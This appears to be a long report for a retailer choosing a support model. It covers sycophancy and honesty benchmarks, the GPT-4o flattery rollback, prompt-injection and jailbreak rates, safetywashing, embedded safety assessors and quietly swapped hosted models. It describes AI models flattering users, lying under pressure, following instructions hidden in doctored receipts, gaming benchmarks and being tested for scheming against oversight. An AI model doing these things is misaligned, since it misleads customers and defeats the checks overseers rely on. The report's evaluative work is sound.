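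The drop to below 1% partly reflects new scoring. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* no longer counts obvious role-play as lying. It now measures sycophancy as the average drop in accuracy when the user adds misleading information, so answers that change from wrong to right can offset those that change from right to wrong. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports slightly worse results than Grok 4.5's on both measures.

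An independent test found considerably more deference in Grok 4.6. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far 18 models' support for a claim shifts with the user's apparent opinion. They used 349 claims and about 11,000 prompts that expressed different degrees of belief without adding evidence. Other AI models estimated the probability that each prompt and each answer implied for the claim. For each claim, the researchers then fitted the line

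ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)) = *α* + *β* × ln(*v* / (1 − *v*))

Here *v* is the user's implied probability, *c* is the model's, and *α* is a constant for each claim. The Pander Score is the average *β* multiplied by 100, so a model whose answers don't depend on the user's opinion scores 0.

| Model | Score in conversation | Score when given a task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
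| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |

Suppose a model treats a claim as 50% likely when the user is neutral. If the user seems 90% sure of the claim, the answer from a model with a score of 14 will imply it is about 58% likely, and the answer from a model with a score of 70 will imply about 82%. Grok-4-1-fast, a faster model from the Grok 4.1 generation, had the highest score on tasks, at 84.

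xAI's results and these can both be right. xAI tests whether a model gives up a correct answer, while the Pander Score also counts a correction that becomes softer when the user seems convinced. The size of the scores is less certain than the order of the models. In conversation, every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one AI model than on those written by another, but this reversed none of the clear differences between models.

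### The GPT-4o update that users liked

User tests can miss a change of this kind, as OpenAI's did with an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Before OpenAI launched the update, automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also given it to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behavior with those of other users. The users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt "slightly off", but they mainly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had liked it.

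By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that several changes together caused the problem, although each had looked beneficial alone. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thinks the changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. These explanations are the company's own early assessment, and it published neither the test results nor an experiment that separates the causes.

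The GPT-4o case concerns OpenAI's own users rather than a public leaderboard, but an Arena vote is also short-term feedback. Someone who votes after a few answers may like praise that would irritate them after several days, or may act on advice before discovering that it was bad. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block a launch over sycophancy even when user tests look good.

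### What 50,000 votes reward

Prolific's HUMAINE study, described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), compares many models. Prolific pays people in the United States and Britain to discuss a topic of their choice with two anonymous models for at least three rounds. Both models receive the same messages. Participants then judge which model did better overall and on four qualities, one of which is "trust, ethics and safety". They can also call a tie. The researchers recruit by age, ethnicity and politics, and weight the results to match the population.

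Participants often couldn't tell the models apart on trust, ethics and safety. They called a tie 65% of the time on these qualities, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. This fits the earlier description of honesty as a quality that buyers can't easily judge through use.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 51 models and 50,769 votes in which the participant picked an overall winner, with data up to June 2026. An AI model scored the conversations for features such as sycophancy and substance (how well the answers achieved the user's goal). Prolific then estimated how much a higher score on each feature improved a model's odds of winning.

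It reports these effects as odds ratios for a difference of one standard deviation between two models' scores. For example, an odds ratio of 1.12 means that a model one standard deviation more sycophantic than an otherwise equal one wins 112 votes for every 100 it loses, or about 53%.

| Feature | Odds ratio, all votes pooled | Odds ratio, controlling for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 |
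| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| Length | 0.94 | 0.96 |

In the pooled figures, a flattering answer may win because people like flattery or because it comes from a model that is better in other ways. The second column controls for each model's overall Bradley–Terry strength. The more flattering side won more often than the two models' strengths would predict, but substance had a larger effect.

Controlling for model strength lowered the odds ratio for flattery from 1.33 to 1.12, which suggests that stronger models tended to give the more flattering answers. If weak models had flattered most, flattering answers would often have lost for other reasons, and the control would have raised the ratio. The ratio for substance also fell, from 1.49 to 1.28, which suggests that stronger models tended to give more substantive answers too. Prolific instead attributes most of the pooled effect to weak models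 that happen to be sycophantic. It also writes that the models that rely on flattery are near the bottom of its ranking, which is hard to reconcile with the drop in the flattery ratio. Comparing each model's average sycophancy score with its rank would settle the question.

Voters also slightly favored unwarranted confidence, as the answer whose confidence better matched what it could justify was less likely to win (odds ratio 0.91). This puts a customer support model at a small disadvantage when its answer expresses uncertainty about whether a return qualifies. Prolific also found that an AI judge gave reasoning models top marks for helpfulness and trustworthiness, but people ranked them in the bottom half.

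Longer answers didn't do better, unlike in the early Arena data that led to style control. Perhaps people who read several rounds of answers have less patience for padding.

Prolific reports that substance beats surface appeal by about 2.5 to 1. It counts a win for substance when the more effective answer won without relying on length or flattery, and a win for surface appeal when a less effective answer won and was longer or more flattering. Most votes fit neither description. The share won on surface appeal has risen from 6.6% toward 9%, and the lead of substance over surface appeal has narrowed from about 10 percentage points in mid-2025 to about 6 in 2026, so the recent ratio may be closer to 1.7 to 1. Prolific attributes this to models becoming more similar in substance, which leaves flattery to decide more of the close contests.

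Prolific also built a corrected ranking that removes the estimated advantage models gain from sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence. It correlated with the ordinary ranking at 0.99. The top four models kept their places, but Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 5th to 10th and Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 9th to 6th. Prolific calls the corrected ranking experimental and advises against treating these shifts as precise.

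The high correlation means that flattery has little influence on the order of the models, but the leading models could still flatter users a lot. A model that wins mainly on substance but also flatters its users will stay near the top without the small advantage it gets from flattery.

The results depend heavily on the AI judge, which may have misclassified warmth as flattery or missed subtle agreement. Prolific doesn't release the conversations, so outsiders can't rescore them with another judge. It also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells access to study participants. Sacra's *Prolific Builds Human Evaluation Platform* describes HUMAINE as a product built on that business. A finding that ordinary people mostly reward substance helps Prolific sell their judgments, although the company also published the less favorable result that they reward sycophancy.

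### How many Arena points is flattery worth?

On Arena's scale, 400 points correspond to ten-to-one odds, so an odds ratio converts to points as follows:

points = 400 × log<sub>10</sub>(odds ratio)

The ratio of 1.12 for sycophancy corresponds to about 20 points, and the ratio of 1.28 for substance to about 43. The pooled ratio of 1.33, which doesn't control for model strength, would give about 50 points for sycophancy.

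An extra 20 points can move a model up several places near the top of a ranking. In the week ending September 6, 2026, 15 points separated first place from tenth on Arena, so 20 more would have put the tenth model in first. On November 22, the gap was 26 points, and 20 more would have put the tenth model in second. Even so, an advantage of this size poses little risk to a buyer who treats small gaps as ties.

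The conversion is rough, mainly because the odds ratio applies to individual answers rather than whole models. A model would gain the full 20 points only if its answers were, on average, one standard deviation more flattering than its rivals'. Most models probably differ by less, because even a flattering model gives many neutral answers. If the average difference were 0.3 standard deviations, the gain would be about 6 points.

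HUMAINE's voters are paid members of the public who talk with both models for several rounds, while Arena's are volunteers who often ask about software, where a model has less opportunity to flatter. Prolific also left out ties, which makes its effects look larger than they would on Arena.

### Does a high rank predict flattery?

Sycophancy tests show no simple relationship between a model's rank and how much it flatters. Claude Fable 5 led Arena in early September 2026 and ranked fourth on HUMAINE in June, yet it had almost no tendency to follow the user's opinion in the conversations that Botas and colleagues tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first on HUMAINE, but *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) places it among the most sycophantic of ten models that responded to people in personal and work conflicts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the least sycophantic of the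 ten.

The two tests shared only some models and measured different behavior, one about facts and the other about conflicts. Their results were still roughly similar by model family, with Claude models low and GLM models high in both. A buyer may therefore learn more about a model's flattery from its developer's recent models than from its rank.

The evidence on factual reliability is more limited. Giskard's *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* reports that Arena's top-ranked models were not necessarily the best at avoiding made-up information. This is a reason to check a model's factual reliability separately, but it doesn't mean popular models are generally less reliable.

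Botas and colleagues did not test the retailer's choice, Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their 18 models included its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which scored 16 in conversation and 65 when the user assigned a task. All 18 models scored higher on tasks, and the researchers counted only tasks in which the truth of the claim clearly mattered. If an employee writes "This customer missed the deadline, draft a refusal" and the order records show otherwise, a model with this tendency may draft the refusal without mentioning the mistake. The retailer should include requests like that in its trial, since the newer model may behave differently.

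### Why a ranking can't show a drift that all models share

Even a ranking free of every distortion described so far could miss an increase in flattery across the industry. If flattery adds the same amount *d* to the appeal of models A and B, the difference between their scores, which is all that the Bradley–Terry formula uses, stays the same:

(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *d*) − (*s*<sub>B</sub> + *d*) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

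Suppose every model on the market endorses a bad business plan 20% of the time this year and 40% next year. If voters like the change equally in all of them, the rankings and the gaps between scores stay the same. If older models stayed in battles, the new ones would pull ahead of them, which could reveal that something had changed. But voters' choices alone wouldn't show whether the new models had become better or only more flattering, and Arena retires many older models anyway.

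Prolific therefore considers flattery a greater danger in training than in rankings. A developer that trains on all votes pooled would reward sycophancy more than twice as strongly as it would after controlling for model quality. If every developer did this, all their models would become more agreeable.

Detecting such a drift requires a measure that doesn't depend on how rival models perform, such as old and new models' answers to the same questions. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest money, and which way the user was leaning. An AI model counted the arguments in each reply for and against the user's preferred choice. On average, every model gave more arguments for that choice than against it. A ranking could show which models favored the user's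 choice most, but not that all of them favored it.

The researchers found no significant trend since 2024, with the share of supporting arguments falling by 0.24 percentage points a year. In Prolific's data, the correlation between how recently a model joined HUMAINE and how sycophantic it was is only about 0.01. Neither result rules out a change in other kinds of flattery, such as taking the user's side in a quarrel. Conlon and Schwardmann had to switch to a newer AI judge for models added after April 2026, which could hide a small change or make one appear.

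They also tested whether users would reward more flattery. In an experiment with 1,500 people, instructing a chatbot to be more sycophantic raised the share of its arguments that supported the user's choice from 62% to 77%. Participants rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary version, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. The ordinary version already favored the user's choice, so people may like some agreement without wanting more of it. If so, competition for users gives developers little reason to make their models either more or less flattering than they are now.

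## What do safety and honesty benchmarks show?

Safety and honesty benchmarks compare each model's answers with a fixed standard, so they can show when all models change in the same way. But "safety" covers several qualities, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| What the test measures | What the tester does | How a support model might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | Asks for help with something illegal or dangerous | Explains how to get a refund for stolen goods |
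| Resistance to manipulation | Adds a trick to a request, or hides instructions in a document | Pays a refund because an uploaded receipt contains an order to do so |
| Invented facts | Asks questions the model may be unable to answer | Makes up a warranty period |
| Honesty under pressure | Gives the model a reason to say something it holds to be false | Denies a known defect to save a sale |
| Sycophancy | Includes the user's opinion in the question | Confirms a wrong return deadline |

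A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score for refusing harmful requests, so buyers also need to know how often a model refuses harmless ones, such as a question about kitchen knives from a retailer's customer. In its model card for Grok 4.1, xAI reports that the reasoning version answered 7% of harmful requests and the faster version 5%. xAI says it wants to avoid excessive refusals, but the card gives no figure for them.

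Models can be manipulated by jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around refusals, or by prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in text that the model reads as part of its work. Grok 4.1's reasoning version answered 2% of requests that included a jailbreak and 7% of requests without one. This difference doesn't show that jailbreaks made the model safer, because the two percentages probably have different denominators. xAI describes the jailbreak test as measuring whether the model answers requests it would otherwise have refused.

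On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injection, attacks succeeded 5% of the time against the reasoning version and 1% against the faster one. Even 5% can be too much for an agent that pays refunds. At that rate, if attempts are independent, someone who uploads 14 doctored receipts has about a 51% chance that at least one will work.

Tests of whether a model makes up facts have to separate not knowing an answer from guessing one. A common measure is the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. The rest of those questions are mostly ones it declines to answer. Here are results for three hypothetical models on 100 questions.

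| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 24 | 6 | 80% |
| Model B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20% |
| Model C | 90 | 8 | 2 | 80% |

B is much better than C at declining questions it can't answer correctly, but C gives fewer wrong answers because it can answer more questions correctly. A retailer with enough staff to take over 40 questions in 100 might still prefer B, since its customers would get "I don't know" instead of a guess. The retailer therefore needs all three counts as well as the rate.

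### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

To call an answer dishonest and not just wrong, a tester has to know what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it isn't pressured to lie. They don't claim that models believe things as people do.

MASK is a three-step test with about 1,500 examples, each built around a known fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%.

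1. Elicit the belief. The tester asks a neutral question three times. For yes-or-no statements, two further questions check whether the model's answers on related details fit. If the answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
2. Apply pressure. A prompt written by a person gives the model a reason to say something false, for example in a press statement.
3. Compare. Another language model works out what each answer claims about the statement, and a program checks whether the claim made under pressure contradicts the belief.

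Accuracy is whether a model's belief matches the facts, and honesty is whether its statement matches its belief. A model answering a question about the poverty rate, for example, could be both accurate and honest, only one of the two, or neither.

| Neutral answer | Answer under pressure | Accurate? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | Yes |
| 11.4% | 4% | Yes | No |
| 15% | 15% | No | Yes |
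| 15% | 11.4% | No | No |

In the last row, the model's statement happens to be true, but MASK still counts it as a lie because it contradicts the model's belief.

Developers have sometimes blurred the distinction between honesty and accuracy. Ren and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2023 model card defined honesty evaluations as tests of whether a model provides accurate and factual information. A model can improve on such a test just by learning more facts.

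The honesty score is one minus the share of examples in which the model lies, so evasive answers and missing beliefs don't lower it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73.4% because it lied in 26.6% of cases, the lowest rate among the ten models in the main results. But none of the ten was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, so Claude must have avoided a clear answer or had no consistent belief in at least 27%. Evasion is better than lying, but it doesn't help a customer who needs to know whether a heater is safe.

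The type of pressure also matters to a buyer. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists MASK's six types. In one, the model must continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and in another, the tester checks whether it repeats an earlier lie. In the type closest to customer support, the operator's instructions privately give the model certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something else. A retailer would learn more from the score on those examples than from the average across all six types.

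MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so a support model would pass if it correctly told a customer that the 30-day return period is over but left out the two-year warranty that would cover the repair.

The grading is also imperfect. When the researchers labeled 150 examples by hand, the automatic grading matched 86.4% of their labels. They also asked GPT-4o after each answer, with the pressure removed, whether it had been truthful, and its replies matched the grading 83.6% of the time. The grading is accurate enough to distinguish Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Grok 2, which lied in 63% of cases, but not to rank models that differ by a few percentage points.

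Newer models can score far better, such as Grok 4.6 with 1.90% under xAI's revised scoring. A rate that low depends heavily on how the grader treats borderline answers. Developers can also train on MASK's 1,000 public examples or on similar ones, so researchers can only check whether a model has learned the test by using the 500 examples they held back. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) likewise argues that it is hard to tell whether a developer's training has simply taught a model to game alignment benchmarks in general.

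### When a safety score mostly restates capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how many safety tests measure something other than general capability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, on 12 capability benchmarks. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, the method behind Epoch AI's general factor, to give each model one capability score. This score accounted for 71% of the variance in the benchmark scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, reversing scores where needed so that higher always meant safer. Finally, they calculated the correlation between each safety ranking and the capability ranking.

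| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Arena | Winning users' votes | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating people alike whatever their age, gender or race | 33% |
| Calibration error | Confidence that matches accuracy | 20% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing despite the trick | −31% |
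| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biology section | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA was as much a capability test as most of the capability benchmarks. The researchers concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability.

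"Safetywashing" treats safety tests that correlate negatively with capability as safe from this misuse, since a developer can't advertise a more capable model with a score that got worse. But for a buyer, the WMDP score still mostly reflects capability, because more capable models answer more of its questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, which counts as a worse safety result. xAI runs the test with its safeguards removed, so Grok 4.1's 87% accuracy on the biology section measures what the model knows rather than what it would tell a customer.

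The choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. Suppose model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and always claims to be 100% sure, while model B answers 60 correctly and always claims to be 60% sure. B's confidence is exactly right and A's is 10 points too high. The Brier score, a popular measure of such forecasts, averages the squared gap between the stated confidence and the result, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better:

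A: 0.9 × (1 − 1)² + 0.1 × (1 − 0)² = 0.10

B: 0.6 × (0.6 − 1)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0)² = 0.24

A gets the better score because it answers more questions correctly, although only B's confidence is a useful guide to how often the retailer should double-check its answers. In the 2024 data, the Brier score had a 95% correlation with accuracy on the same questions, compared with 20% for a measure of only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy.

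A safety score that follows capability is still useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions will mislead fewer customers. But a retailer that has already compared capability scores would be counting the same advantage twice. A correlation of 81% means that capability accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in the models' TruthfulQA ranks. The remaining third is new information, which is easiest to see by comparing a model with others of similar capability. If the others score around 80% and it scores 65%, the retailer has reason to find out why.

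Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove that a test is good. Random scores would also have a correlation near zero.

The later MASK study supports the distinction between knowledge and conduct. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a correlation of 87%) but tended to be less honest (−60%). The researchers infer that honesty depends more on design decisions and later training than on scale. The study isn't independent confirmation, because six of its sixteen researchers had also worked on *Safetywashing*.

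Newer evidence complicates the 2024 results. Desai and colleagues found that tests of the same safety concept often disagree, so the part of a safety score that capability doesn't explain may not measure one stable trait. Claude Fable 5 had a low Pander Score in conversation, which shows that a highly capable model need not be sycophantic, though one model can't disprove a correlation.

### Why developers' results are hard to compare

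Two developers that publish a score for the same quality may have measured different things. xAI tested Grok 4.1's refusals on its own collection of several thousand harmful requests, with another AI model as the grader and the system prompt from its own consumer product. Nobody outside the company can run a competitor's model through the same test.

Outsiders also can't easily notice mistakes. xAI's collection contains requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian, but in November 2025 the company disclosed that the results in its previous model cards covered only the English ones. It warned that the new results weren't directly comparable with the old. Suppose a model answers 1% of harmful requests in English and 8% in each of the other five languages, for an average of almost 7%. A retailer with customers in Japan would have relied on the 1% figure, even though the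 rate in Japanese was 8%.

Developers can use the same public benchmark and still calculate the result differently. If a model has a consistent belief on 700 of MASK's 1,000 public questions and lies on 210 of them, its lying rate is 21% of all questions or 30% of those on which it could have lied. Both calculations are reasonable, and the MASK paper uses both in different sections. A buyer who compares one developer's 21% with another's 30% would see a difference that comes only from the calculation.

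Developers also hire outsiders to test models before release. OpenAI describes this as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, and for GPT-5 it included tests of deception. Outside testing makes the results more credible, but not necessarily comparable across developers. For example, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the organization tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage in July 2026 and compared it with recent OpenAI models and unreleased versions, which is of little help to a buyer choosing between OpenAI and Google. The developer may also decide what appears in its model card. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its cards "where possible and relevant".

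In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic as saying that designing such tests involves "an enormous number of degrees of freedom", so no single team can try every useful scenario. The tests used long simulated conversations about difficult, high-stakes situations instead of ordinary use. They were good for discovering unexpected behavior, but a retailer couldn't use them to estimate how often a support model would mislead a customer.

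### The same test for every company

Most of these differences disappear when an outside organization gives every model the same test. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and universities, introduced one such test, AILuminate, in December 2024. It covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, privacy violations and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine. Half of its 24,000 prompts are for practice, and the other half stay hidden for the official test. The same set of AI graders judges every model's answers.

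AILuminate compares a model's share of unacceptable answers with that of a reference system and assigns one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. "Good" covers everything from half to one and a half times the reference system's rate, so two models graded "Good" can differ threefold in how often they give unacceptable answers. The grades are still more useful for comparing companies than refusal rates from different private tests. However, AILuminate mainly measures whether a model gives harmful answers to single prompts, so a high grade is no evidence that the model admits mistakes or resists flattering a customer.

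Outsiders can also apply a common procedure inside several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR reports that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR was assessing the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against their developers' intentions. The report is a good example of how to examine four companies at once, but a retailer can't use it to learn which of their products is most honest with customers.

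### Assessors with inside access

In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors deeper access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR was receiving access similar to an employee's. The company argued that it can't publish all safety-relevant information because some would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions.

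*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the six METR employees publish. But Anthropic can require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

A developer's right to redact an outside review can matter more than its right to block it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic block the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the company's internal risk report. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information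 could help other AI developers move faster.

METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made these redactions, describe the important ones and publish its main conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. This is good evidence that METR can disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers can't check most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions.

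OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. It had already published principles for outside assessors in September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these principles include time for the company to fix problems before the findings appear.

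The four agreements differ. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to undermine attempts to control them. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

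Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It may publish results only about released models, while the unredacted report goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce will list what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

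| Assessor and company | What it examines | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, including how much they speed up AI research | Its conclusions, minus information Anthropic redacts |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, with limits on what employees tell it |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Selected findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
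| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run by trial and error, and the systems that monitor for it | Its conclusions, subject to OpenAI's redactions and delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception and manipulation | Results on released models only |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics objected that the agreements offer much less. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Talking to employees helps assessors discover what they have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak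 to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

A buyer can't use these assessments to rank Anthropic against OpenAI. METR works at both, but at Anthropic it has published on how AI speeds up research, while at OpenAI it will examine one training run and its monitoring. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues in EconoTimes that access and repeatable tests both matter. Without repeatable tests, a critical report on one company may only mean that its assessors looked harder or were allowed to publish more.

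Transluce's project is the most relevant of the five to the retailer because it examines whether the tests behind OpenAI's honesty claims detect what they are meant to. If the tests miss deception, a low published rate would be weak evidence that the model is honest. Transluce's staff were due to start in early December 2026, so the retailer won't have their findings before the new year.

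## Does the model a buyer gets behave like the one tested?

A published score describes a model run with a particular tester's instructions, settings and hardware. The model a buyer gets can behave differently for two reasons. It may differ from what the tester ran, as when Meta entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on Arena. Or it may be identical but behave differently when it detects a test.

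### One model, several products

Developers often sell the same trained model in more than one form. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity, so anyone can buy it, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. A test of Mythos therefore does not show how often Fable's safeguards will block a harmless request.

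Safeguards can change which model answers. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, when a prompt triggered Fable 5's safeguards in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Through the API, which businesses use to connect their software to a model, the same prompts produced a refusal unless the tester chose to retry them on Opus.

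The score depends on how the tester handles blocked tasks. In an invented example, the safeguards block 5 of 100 tasks, Fable solves 76 of the other 95, and Opus can solve 3 of the blocked ones. The score is 76% if refusals count as failures, 79% if Opus answers the blocked tasks, and 80% if the tester leaves them out.

Developers also run some safety tests without the protections that customers get. Anthropic notes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that it tested the model as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production, so the product may refuse more than those results suggest. Safeguards can also change soon after launch. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, and by June 11 it had changed how its safeguards on AI-development requests behaved and rewritten their description.

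### How a customer profile changes the answers

A support model rarely receives a customer's question alone. The retailer's software may add the customer's name, past orders and earlier complaints, which a benchmark leaves out. In the Meta study that also analyzed Arena votes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured how such additions affect sycophancy. They wrote 3,298 messages, each from the point of view of an invented person, that invited a model to agree with something it should have questioned. Fourteen models answered every message with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

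The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. All 14 models became more agreeable, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% when the user seemed closed to disagreement, 17% in the middle group and 14% when the user seemed open to it. If the three groups were about equally large, the overall rate rose from roughly 22% to 29%.

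The extra text alone didn't cause the increase, since a profile of a different person made little difference and a long conversation about science and mathematics slightly lowered the rate. Placing that conversation between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect from 7 points to about 4.

The people and messages were artificial, so the 7 points don't predict how often a real shop's model will give in. The result is still good evidence that a sycophancy score from a test without profiles can be too favorable for a product that uses them. The retailer could try, for example, leaving the profile out when the model checks whether a return qualifies.

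### When a host serves something else

Many companies host open-weight models such as Llama and charge for access. A host can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing its numbers less precisely, and may not tell customers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a way to check. The buyer sends the same prompts several times to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then counts how many positions in two answers contain the same token. If *S* is the average number of matches between two answers to the same prompt, the test calculates

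*D* = *S*<sub>host, host</sub> + *S*<sub>copy, copy</sub> − 2 × *S*<sub>host, copy</sub>

If the host and the copy run the same model with the same settings, an answer from the host resembles one from the copy as much as two answers from the copy resemble each other, so *D* is close to zero. If the host has changed the model, the last term tends to shrink and *D* rises. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught alterations such as quantization 77% of the time.

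In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied the test to 31 versions of four Llama models, offered by nine companies. It flagged 11, and each test cost less than $1. At the 5% false-alarm rate used in their simulations, it would flag one or two of the 31 by chance. Some versions differed from Meta's original more than a different model would have. But the test detects changes in a model's output, which aren't necessarily for the worse, and the services on sale in late 2026 may be better or worse than those of 2024.

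In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a riskier part of the market, "shadow APIs". These unofficial resellers offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini at a discount or in countries where the developers don't sell them. They identified 17 such services and audited three popular ones. Of the 24 model offerings they checked, 11 (46%) failed an identity test that compares a model's answers with known patterns, and another three differed substantially from the official version.

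Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of questions correctly on the medical benchmark MedQA through Google's own service, but about 37% through the resellers. Harmfulness scores through the resellers were lower than the official model's in some cases and nearly twice as high in others.

Zhang and colleagues chose the three services partly for their popularity and don't generalize to the other 14, so the 46% isn't an estimate for the whole market. They also excluded documented channels such as Microsoft's Azure, so the study gives buyers a reason to avoid anonymous resellers but isn't evidence against established cloud companies. A failed identity test suggests that a model was swapped but doesn't prove it.

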